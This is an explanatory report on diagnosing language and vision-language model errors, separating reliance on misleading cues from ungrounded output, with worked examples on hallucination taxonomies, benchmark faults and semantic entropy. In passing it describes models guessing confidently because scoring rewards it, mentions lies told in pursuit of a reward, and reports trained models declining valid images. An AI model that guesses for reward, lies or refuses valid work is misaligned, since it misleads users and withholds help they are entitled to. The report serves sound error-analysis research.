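# Diagnosing AI errors: telling reliance on misleading cues from ungrounded output

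## Two kinds of wrong answer and why the difference matters

Diagnosing an AI error means finding out why a model produced a particular wrong output. This report covers language models, which generate text, and vision-language models, which also take images as input. Sometimes a model errs because it follows a pattern that holds in its training data but misleads in the case at hand, and sometimes because it asserts something it had no evidence for. The wrong answers from these two causes can look much the same.

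Suppose a user asks a language model for the birthplace of Anton Brelkov, a name the user made up. The model answers "Russia" because surnames ending in "-kov" often appear with Russian birthplaces in its training text. Now suppose a clinic asks a vision-language model what a wrist X-ray shows. The upload fails, so the model receives only the question, but it still describes a hairline fracture. Both answers are specific and confident, and neither shows what caused it. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around the surname pattern. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that every leading model they tested described images it had never received, and they named these descriptions mirages.

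### Cues and shortcuts

Much of the vocabulary for the surname error comes from research on image classifiers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one of their examples, most training photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network that detects grass scores well but fails on a cow on a beach. An ordinary test set will not expose the problem, because developers usually draw it at random from the same pool as the training photographs, and most of its cows stand on grass too.

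*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation in the data as spurious when it links the right answer to an input feature that is irrelevant to solving the task as intended. A shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. An investigator who finds "-kov" and "Russia" side by side in the training text has therefore found a possible cause of error, but still has to show that the model relied on it.

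Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time in front of water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background and ignore the bird. Others come from how someone collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The correlation between surname and birthplace exists in the world, so a surname is a fair guide to birthplace across a population, but it provides no evidence about a person who does not exist. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task, since a classifier that sorts photographs by habitat should rely on the background.

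A spurious cue is a feature of the input that correlates with an answer in the training data but does not make that answer true in the case at hand. A wrong output is a cue-driven error if it changes when the cue is changed without changing the correct answer.

### What an answer can rest on

An output is grounded when evidence supports it. Anyone diagnosing an error has to specify whether that evidence is a document or image the user supplied or a fact the model learned in training. This choice can determine whether an answer counts as an error, as an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows. A model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might mark this as an error because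 it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who works on general factual questions might accept it.

Hallucination is the field's broad word for confident output that is false or unsupported, and researchers differ over which of the two they mean. Liu and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the chosen reference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also studies plausible falsehoods, but it notes a common alternative definition, which is output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions classify lucky guesses differently. A model that has no information about someone's birthday and picks a date at random will be right about once in 365 tries. That correct answer is not a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, but the model had no more evidence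 for it than for the wrong ones. The term "ungrounded output" includes such answers because it means output that asserts something for which the model had no supporting evidence, whether or not it is true.

For images, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give grounding a numerical form. They compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers with one image and with another:

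G = average of KL( p(answer | question, image) ‖ p(answer | question, other image) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. G is zero exactly when the image makes no difference to the answers. A value above zero shows that the answers depend on the image, but not that the image supports them, because the network that relies on grass also depends on the photograph.

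### How a model produces an answer

Several of the diagnostic tests make sense only if you know how a language model generates text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can yield different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

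Temperature (T) is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 1 these stay the same. The likelier token's probability rises to about 0.94 at T = 0.5 and drops to about 0.67 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software picks that token almost every time. A low temperature therefore makes the output more consistent without adding any evidence for it.

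Outside testers often can no longer set the temperature. The programmer Simon Willison found in Anthropic's developer notes that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports it. According to Nette's documentation page *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on return an error if a request includes a temperature, while Gemini and DeepSeek silently ignore the setting. An error is more helpful, because a tester who doesn't know the setting was ignored may record "temperature 0" for a run that used another value.

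How a model spreads probability across possible answers can help distinguish the two kinds of error. A strong cue can put most of the probability on one answer, so that the model repeats the same mistake across runs. When neither a fact nor a cue favours any answer, the probability may be spread over many answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the real date is in autumn.

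Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute for a particular input, between the prompt and the output probabilities. They change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. An investigator who can read the activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict some property of the output. Probes are appealing because a good deal can't be seen in the text. *Mirage Probes* (2026) starts from the problem that, when a model has received an image, the output alone cannot show whether the model used it.

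### Errors that belong to both kinds

Whether a cue drove an answer and whether evidence supported it are separate questions. An error can therefore have one fault, both or neither.

| | Evidence supported the answer | No evidence supported the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A cue drove the answer** | A customer file lists an old address and a current one. The model gives the old one because it stands first, where current addresses usually stand. | The model gives an invented person a Russian birthplace because the surname ends in "-kov". |
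| **No cue drove the answer** | The model correctly copies a price from a supplied list that is out of date. | DeepSeek-V3 gives three different wrong birthdays for the same man. |

The surname error is cue-driven if changing the surname changes the country the model gives. It is ungrounded either way, because there are no facts about an invented person. The old address does appear in the file, but the model chose that line because of its position. The price list error comes from the evidence, so looking for its cause inside the model would be wasted effort. The birthdays are the least certain case because they show no obvious cue, but three answers are too few to rule one out, and 1 January could be a kind of default.

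The fracture reported on the missing X-ray belongs in the right-hand column because the answer is ungrounded, but only a test can show whether it is also cue-driven. If the question mentioned a fall, that word may have prompted the model to report a fracture. If removing the word changes the finding, the answer is both cue-driven and ungrounded.

The cow on the beach complicates the distinction in another way. Suppose the network labels it a camel. Nothing in the photograph supports "camel", so the error belongs in the same cell as the surname. But the photograph did support "cow". An answer can lack support because the evidence was missing or because the model failed to use evidence it had. Here the model already had the evidence, so sending the photograph again would not correct the error.

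### Why the repair depends on the cause

The usual remedy for a cue-driven error is to change the data. Developers can add training cases in which the cue does not predict the answer, or remove the cue from the input. Geirhos and colleagues report that modified training data has worked against particular shortcuts, such as classifying objects by texture and ignoring their shape. More of the original kind of data rarely helps. Removing the cue can also fail if another feature carries the same information. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names made no difference because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

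The remedy for an ungrounded output is to supply evidence (a fresh upload, an attached document, a search) or to use a model that declines when the evidence is missing. Standard practice does little to encourage declining, because most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is more than declining earns, however small p is. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that persists through the later stages of training to this scoring.

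Ahmed and colleagues find a related weakness in how vision-language models learn. They prove that when the question mostly determines the answer, the best model that ignores images has a training loss only slightly above the optimum. The gap equals the information the image adds once the question is known. Training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never corrects a model for answering without an image.

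Their fix supplies those cases. The first stage trains the model to match questions with their images. The second pairs each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field, and trains the model to decline in the last three cases. Over 15 training runs on 10 base models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 0.450–0.882 to 0.029–0.181. But models also declined on some valid images, at rates from 0.035 to 0.250 in four runs of one model.

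General training in refusal had no such effect in their comparisons, and a strong cue makes it even less effective. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models that had learned to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often as the link between surname and attribute grew stronger. The models were small (at most a billion parameters) and trained on artificial biographies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, if a team assumes the Brelkov answer simply reflects a lack of evidence and responds with refusal training, the cue may make that training ineffective.

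### What the diagnostician can reach

Which tests someone can run depends on their access to the system. Work on auditing usually divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access covers everything in the model, including the weights. A fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, covers information about how developers built the system, including its training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) instead uses it for access to a deployed system's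 logs, system prompts and document stores, without the model's weights. Because the labels vary in meaning, it is safer to list what someone can access.

| Access | Tests it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Resampling (the identical prompt, many times); re-elicitation (the same question in other words or with other settings); cue edits (changing only the suspected cue); evidence removal (withholding or replacing the document or image); asking the model for its reasons |
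| Token probabilities | Measuring how far an edit shifts the probability of an answer, even when the text of the answer stays the same |
| Weights and activations | Training probes; altering activations and watching the output; trial repairs by further training |
| Training data | Counting how often the cue and the answer occur together; checking whether the data contained the fact at all |

Most people who get a wrong answer from a deployed model can examine little besides its outputs. Charnock and colleagues note that this is often true even of outside evaluators who test leading models for dangerous capabilities. Token probabilities have become harder to get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message refusing them for reasoning models, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1. Output-only access still has advantages.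 *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that anyone can query a system repeatedly, and that the results reflect how it would behave in practice. Those results apply only while the system stays the same, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers update models without announcing it.

A company that runs another firm's model also has its own logs, which may partly answer the question about the missing X-ray before any test. If the request contained no image, the description of the fracture was not based on one. The full context that the model received, including text and attachments, seldom lasts long, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting such short-lived material first.

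Training data is usually the hardest to get. Even white-box access typically leaves it out, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 remain speculative, however, because the researchers could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2, the dataset with the suspected correlation, even though anyone can download Llama-4's weights.

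## How researchers classify the causes of wrong outputs

To choose among these tests, an investigator needs a list of possible causes, but researchers have not agreed on one. Some classify errors by comparing the output with its source or with facts about the world. Others ask whether the model had the relevant knowledge, or what led it to its answer. A single wrong answer can therefore have several labels, only some of which help in deciding how to fix the error.

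### Comparing the output with its source or with the world

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces through the literature an early division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that nobody can check against the source. For example, a summary of a patient's notes makes an intrinsic error if it moves an operation from May to June, and an extrinsic error if it adds an allergy that the notes never mention, even if the patient has that allergy.

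Kalai and colleagues define these two terms slightly differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or external reality, so an added claim that happens to be true no longer counts as a hallucination. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the prompt contains everything needed to answer.

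Another common division separates factuality errors, which misstate facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the input. For example, if a passage gives an address for Sherlock Holmes, the reply that he has no real address is true but unfaithful to the passage.

With either division, an investigator knows what to check the answer against, but not why the model went wrong. A model that misreports a price from a supplied list may have relied on a line's position in the list, or may never have received the list. For models that take images, *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a cause by separating perception errors, in which the model misreads the image, from reasoning errors, in which it draws a wrong conclusion from what it read.

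### Misleading associations as a cause of hallucination

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier research concentrated on two sources of hallucination: mistakes in the training data and limits on what a model can memorise and recall. The surname guess can occur without either. Even if every biography in the training data were accurate and the model had learned them all, "-kov" would still lead it to associate an unfamiliar name with Russia. They also prove, for a simplified class of models, that any model that generalises well will rely on such correlations. If that holds more widely, correcting the data will not be enough to remove this kind of error.

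Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, extend the idea to hallucination in general. They measure how strongly a group of words in the input goes with a group of words in the output:

Ψ = log [ P(output words appear, given the input words) / P(output words appear) ]

The words in a group must keep their order but need not be adjacent. Ψ is positive when the input words make the output words more likely. In one example, the prompt is about a successful singer born in New York, and the answer has begun with "El". The correct continuation is Elvis Crespo, but the model produces Elton John, who was not born there. Adding a sentence about never having watched *The Lion King* makes Elton John even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

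On this account, a model errs when the associations that favour a wrong answer add up to more than those that favour the right one. If the wrong answer wins by a wide margin, the model is confidently wrong. Sun and colleagues place shortcuts and spurious correlations in this category. If the two totals are nearly equal, random sampling determines the answer. This happens with very rare facts, because both totals are close to zero. The account therefore covers both the surname guess and the scattered birthdays.

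Its breadth is also a weakness, because the term "misleading association" then covers cases where no association favours any answer and the real problem is missing knowledge. Sun and colleagues offer this part of their work as intuition, and the sum is exact only if the groups of words occur independently of one another, which words in a sentence rarely do.

A medical taxonomy gives the position some further support. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the Kim and Gal team) sorts medical hallucinations into five clusters: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, incomplete chains of reasoning, and fabricated sources or guidelines. The spurious-correlation cluster includes bias learned from training data, such as a claim that patients of a certain background rarely develop a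 condition, which clearly involves a spurious cue. But it also includes the merging of unrelated facts, such as advice to put insulin on the skin to treat an infection and high blood sugar together, which may not.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) study answers that are wrong and arbitrary. They exclude consistent errors learned from false training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They consider it unhelpful to use one word for all of these. An error that occurs every time a particular surname appears would be among those excluded.

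Much of this dispute depends on whether hallucination means a plausible falsehood or ungrounded output. The surname guess is both, but the old address from the customer file is only a plausible falsehood. So if hallucination means ungrounded output, only some cue-driven errors are hallucinations. Both camps agree that methods that look for variation between answers will miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

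### Missing facts and rewarded guesses

Kalai and colleagues can explain confident errors without appealing to a misleading cue. The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. They assume that all of this text is true and show that a model that matches it well should still be expected to make errors. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then match the text badly.

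The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Take all plausible statements and divide them into valid ones and errors. Then build a test set, half of it valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half of it errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. The two error rates are then linked:

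generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's own outputs pass the threshold and how often real training text does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the gap were large, rescaling the model's probabilities could reduce its training loss. For birthdays the ratio is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates. When both are small, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones.

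A model cannot infer some facts from others. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help it with the next person's, so it needs to have seen that date in training. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already worked on lower bounds of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The newer paper estimates the share of unseen facts with Alan Turing's method, which uses the fraction of observations that occur exactly once to estimate how much remains unobserved. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then roughly a fifth of birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, and it should get at least about that many wrong.

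The exact bound is looser. With s for the share of facts seen once and N for the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99 per cent probability that:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20 per cent and calibration is perfect, this guarantees an error rate of about 8 per cent with a million examples and about 18 per cent with a hundred million.

This part of the argument doesn't cover the surname guess, because surnames do predict birthplaces. Kalai and colleagues allow for other sources of error, including false training text, unfamiliar questions and models poorly suited to a task. For example, the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" are hard for a model to count because it receives the word in chunks of several letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets the number right by spelling the word out first.

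Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training leaves so many of these errors in place because the scoring makes a guess worth more than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising wrong answers to match. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one. A guess with probability p of being right then gains p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

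This is a strong explanation of why confident errors are common, but it is little help in explaining any single error, because the bounds describe rates over many questions. They also apply most directly to models fresh from pretraining, since later training can disrupt calibration, as it did for GPT-4. The argument does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and declined all others would never hallucinate. Giving a model a search tool has limited benefit, because the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

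### Sorting errors by behaviour alone

Kim and colleagues doubt that anyone outside a model can establish which facts it contains. A wrong answer looks the same whether the fact was missing from the training data or is stored where no prompt reaches it. They therefore classify an error by asking the question again in different words or with different settings, without adding information. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does but at least one answer expresses doubt, they call it expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. If no answer is correct or expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

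One argument for a common behavioural standard is that researchers define hallucination inconsistently. In an audit of 91 papers, 35 per cent defined it as a confident error, 40 per cent as any factual error, 21 per cent as output unfaithful to a source and 4 per cent as inconsistency within a response. The same study included a survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

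The better argument for the labels is that they predict which repairs work. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based methods on two fairly small models. The methods corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4 per cent of the confabulations they detected. They were given only the original question, so the difference doesn't simply follow from how the labels were defined.

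The labels depend on which prompts the tester tries. A further rewording can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, and in their experiments adding one instruction inviting "I don't know" cut the share of confabulations from 36 to 4 per cent. A more serious problem is that a faithful rewording usually keeps the misleading cue. Every version of the question about Anton Brelkov contains his surname, so a wrong guess based on it can survive every rewording and get the same label as an error about a fact the model never learned.

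An outsider can't see the cause of a wrong output directly, but can investigate it by changing a suspected cue and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues' definition of "confabulation" conflicts with an established one from Farquhar and colleagues, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as a wrong answer that is sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names G12D. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, this error cannot be a confabulation because the model sometimes answers correctly.

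| What happens over many attempts | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time, however the question is worded | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Different wrong answers, never the right one, never any doubt | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion, if the original answer was wrong |

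Both meanings partly fit the medical sense of confabulation, which is filling gaps in memory with false accounts that the speaker believes. Kim and colleagues emphasise the gap, while Farquhar and colleagues emphasise the arbitrary filling. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* combines the two, using the word for answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that vary between samples. The medical taxonomy treats confabulation as another word for hallucination.

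The differing definitions of "confabulation" can mislead a team choosing tools. Farquhar and colleagues' detector compares the meanings of repeated answers, so it can catch the sotorasib error. It will miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time, which is a confabulation only in Kim and colleagues' sense. An incident report should say whether the answers changed across repeated attempts and avoid the word "confabulation."

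### Choosing a repair

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) organize their scheme around repair. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, they sort causes by whether they arise in the data, in training or at inference, when the model generates its answer, and match each to methods of detection and repair. They accept that the stages overlap. Their evidence comes from only 30 papers, partly because they dropped 58 candidates whose full text they couldn't obtain.

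Four errors show how the schemes compare. The first is the surname guess. The second is an invented court case. Kalai and Vempala report that lawyers were fined $5,000 for a filing that contained such cases. The third is the description of a fracture from an X-ray the model never received. In the fourth, a model names Sydney as Australia's capital under one wording of the question and Canberra under all the others.

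| Scheme | Surname guess | Invented court case | Missing X-ray | Sydney under one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic or extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Factuality or faithfulness | Factuality | Factuality | Faithfulness | Factuality |
| Kim and colleagues | Confabulation, if no wording brings out doubt | Confabulation, if no wording brings out a real case or doubt | Poor fit: no wording can supply the image | Semantic illusion |
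| Farquhar and colleagues | Not a confabulation if the answer is always "Russia" | Confabulation if the case changes between runs | Confabulation if the finding changes between runs | Not a confabulation if that wording always gives "Sydney" |
| Sun and colleagues | A strong wrong association | Probably no strong association | Unknown until someone edits the question | The wrong association wins under that wording |
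| Kalai and colleagues | Not an arbitrary fact, but guessing pays | Rare fact, and guessing pays | Unfamiliar input, and guessing pays | Not a missing fact |
| Medical taxonomy | Spurious correlation | Fabricated source | No clear cluster | Factual error |
| Lamba and colleagues | Data | Data and training | Training | Inference |

The intrinsic–extrinsic division gives all four errors the same label, so it doesn't help people choose between repairs. The factuality–faithfulness division separates the X-ray error from the others, which is enough reason to check the upload.

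Kim and colleagues' labels are the best place to start when the question has a known answer. Researchers can use them to identify the Sydney error as one that a change of prompt may fix, before anyone pays for a search system. In 15 per cent of the 91 audited papers, researchers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and in most of those papers they had never tried rewording the question.

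For errors that persist after rewording, the behavioural label is not enough. The remedy it implies is to supply knowledge, which suits the invented court case, although methods that add outside knowledge corrected only about 20 per cent of confabulations in Kim and colleagues' tests, possibly because they often didn't add what the model lacked. Supplying knowledge can't fix the surname guess, because Brelkov doesn't exist and there is nothing to look up. The model has to learn to decline despite the cue. The investigator therefore needs to know what drove the answer, which makes Sun and colleagues' distinction between a strong wrong association and no association at all useful.

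Some evidence suggests that giving a model a detailed diagnosis of its errors improves accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained a model to mark the errors in another model's answers about images, name their types and explain them. Feeding this diagnosis back raised accuracy from 68.8 to 81.2 per cent for one model and from 33.0 to 50.3 per cent for another. However, the feedback also included suggested corrections, so the gains cannot be attributed to the type labels alone.

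Sorting errors by the stage that caused them is mainly useful to developers, who can change the data and the training. A customer of a deployed model can usually change only the prompt, the supplied evidence and perhaps a few settings, whichever stage caused the error.

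## Confirming the error and repeating the question

Before looking for the cause of a wrong answer, an investigator should confirm that it is wrong and find out exactly what the model received. These checks take little effort and are enough to explain some apparent errors. For the rest, the simplest test is to send the model the identical prompt many times and see whether the answer changes.

### Checking the reference answer

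People call an answer wrong when it disagrees with a reference, such as an answer key, a set of automatic tests or an expert's opinion. Two 2026 audits found that references in well-known benchmarks are often faulty.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. On 11 May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a revised version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42 per cent, which may include less serious errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, which was about as unreliable as the rest.

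SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can make a requested change to real software, using automatic tests to decide whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and these were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent.

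Most of the faults fell into four groups. Some tests required details that the instructions did not mention. Some instructions left out a requirement, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults can make competent work look like a failure. The fourth is tests that check too little, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 per cent.

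These percentages are shares of tasks, and the share of apparent model errors that are really grading errors could be much higher. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. At 80.3 per cent, a model fails about 144 tasks. Even the lower count includes 200 broken tasks, so in principle every failure could be on a broken one. The true share depends on how many broken tasks the model passed, which can't be worked out from the audit's totals. But as models improve, they make fewer real mistakes while the faulty tasks remain, so a failure by a strong model gives more reason to suspect the reference.

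OpenAI's engineers had to form their own view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they read the automatic analysis. Anyone checking a single disputed answer can similarly ask a second person to work out the answer without seeing the model's.

### Checking what the model received

Reading the log can show that a model marked wrong never submitted an answer. On FrontierMath, a model can run code while it works on a problem, and the exchange ends at a million tokens whether or not it has submitted an answer. It scores zero for a wrong answer or no answer. The answer must be a short program that runs within 30 seconds, so a zero may come from the token limit or slow code rather than a mathematical mistake. Code that the model runs along the way returns only what it prints, so if the model omits the print command, it never receives the result. Epoch AI recommends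 reading the logs of the public problems as the best way to understand the test's settings.

If the question is about a document or an image, the investigator should open the file the model received, because the log can list a file name even if the scan was blank or the document was cut off halfway. If the system searches for its own evidence, the log should show what the search returned.

The software around the model can also be at fault. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, found problems in the framework it used to run SWE-bench Pro and contributed fixes. CAIS's paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the group then checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4, and recorded its hardware because this may affect the results. An investigator can do a smaller check by rerunning a few questions that the system is known to handle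 well. If the system now fails those, the set-up is the more likely cause.

The investigator also needs the exact model version and settings. Providers can change a model without notice, so a rerun may test a different model from the one that made the error. An error that doesn't recur may simply be rare. If the model makes it in one run out of ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that it won't appear in any of ten reruns.

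Finally, the full answer may express doubt that a shorter record leaves out. Suppose a model writes "possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure" and the software stores only "3 July". The record then makes a guess look like a confident error. Kim and colleagues don't count an answer that expresses doubt as a hallucination, so leaving out the doubt changes the label.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

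For resampling, each copy of the prompt should go into a new conversation. Comparing the exact words of the answers doesn't work well, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" differ as text but give the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues instead measure how widely the meanings vary, which they call semantic entropy. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
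2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, and a second language model can judge this.
3. Calculate the entropy from the share of answers in each group.

With p for a group's share and ln for the natural logarithm, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose someone asks ten times for the city where the invented Anton Brelkov was born. The model answers Moscow five times, Kazan three times and Omsk twice, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

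H = 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 ≈ 1.03

The entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers had been Moscow, there would be one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten different cities would give the maximum for ten answers, ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The split of five, three and two then scores about 0.45.

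This calculation only counts answers, so it works with output-only access. Farquhar and colleagues call it the discrete version. Their main version also uses the probability that the model gave each answer, averaged over its tokens so that long answers don't look unlikely just because they are long. The two performed about equally well, which helps now that token probabilities are harder to get.

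### Choices that change the result

The result depends on how the tester groups the answers. Moscow, Kazan and Omsk are all in Russia, so grouping the same ten answers by country reduces the entropy from 1.03 to 0. The variation between cities suggests that the model has no fact to draw on, while the agreement on the country fits a guess based on the surname. A tester who groups only by city could miss this sign that the model relied on a cue.

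Automatic grouping also makes mistakes. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one printed answer and to "1 October 1998" in two others. The software put these in separate groups, which gives an entropy of 0.64 for the three answers, although they don't conflict. In a blog post on their work, Farquhar and colleagues report the opposite mistake. When the question was which organ encephalitis inflames, the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. They advise anyone who uses the method to check some groupings by hand.

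Other researchers group answers differently. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes one claim at a time and sorts the resampled answers by whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. With only three groups, the entropy can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. A value of 1.03 is close to that maximum but less than half the maximum for ten freely grouped answers, so semantic entropy figures from different set-ups are not comparable.

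Temperature also affects how often repeated samples agree. When a model has two possible answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises a probability of 0.8 to about 0.94. The chance that ten samples all give the likelier answer then rises from about 11 to about 55 per cent, although the model itself has not changed. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. If a model rejects or ignores the temperature setting, the tester has to accept the provider's choice and should record that the temperature could not be set.

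More samples help, but even ten matching answers don't rule out that the model often answers differently. If other answers made up 26 per cent of its output, ten samples would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. With 25 samples, the number used in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, the chance would be the same if other answers made up 11 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues consider about five samples enough for flagging doubtful answers across many questions, but someone investigating one important error can reasonably take more.

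### How well semantic entropy detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. They used six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, for 30 combinations in total. For each question, they generated ten answers, plus one at a low temperature that they marked for correctness. Some questions came with a passage containing the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

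Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, so the grouping step accounts for much of the method's success. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on its activations scored 0.687.

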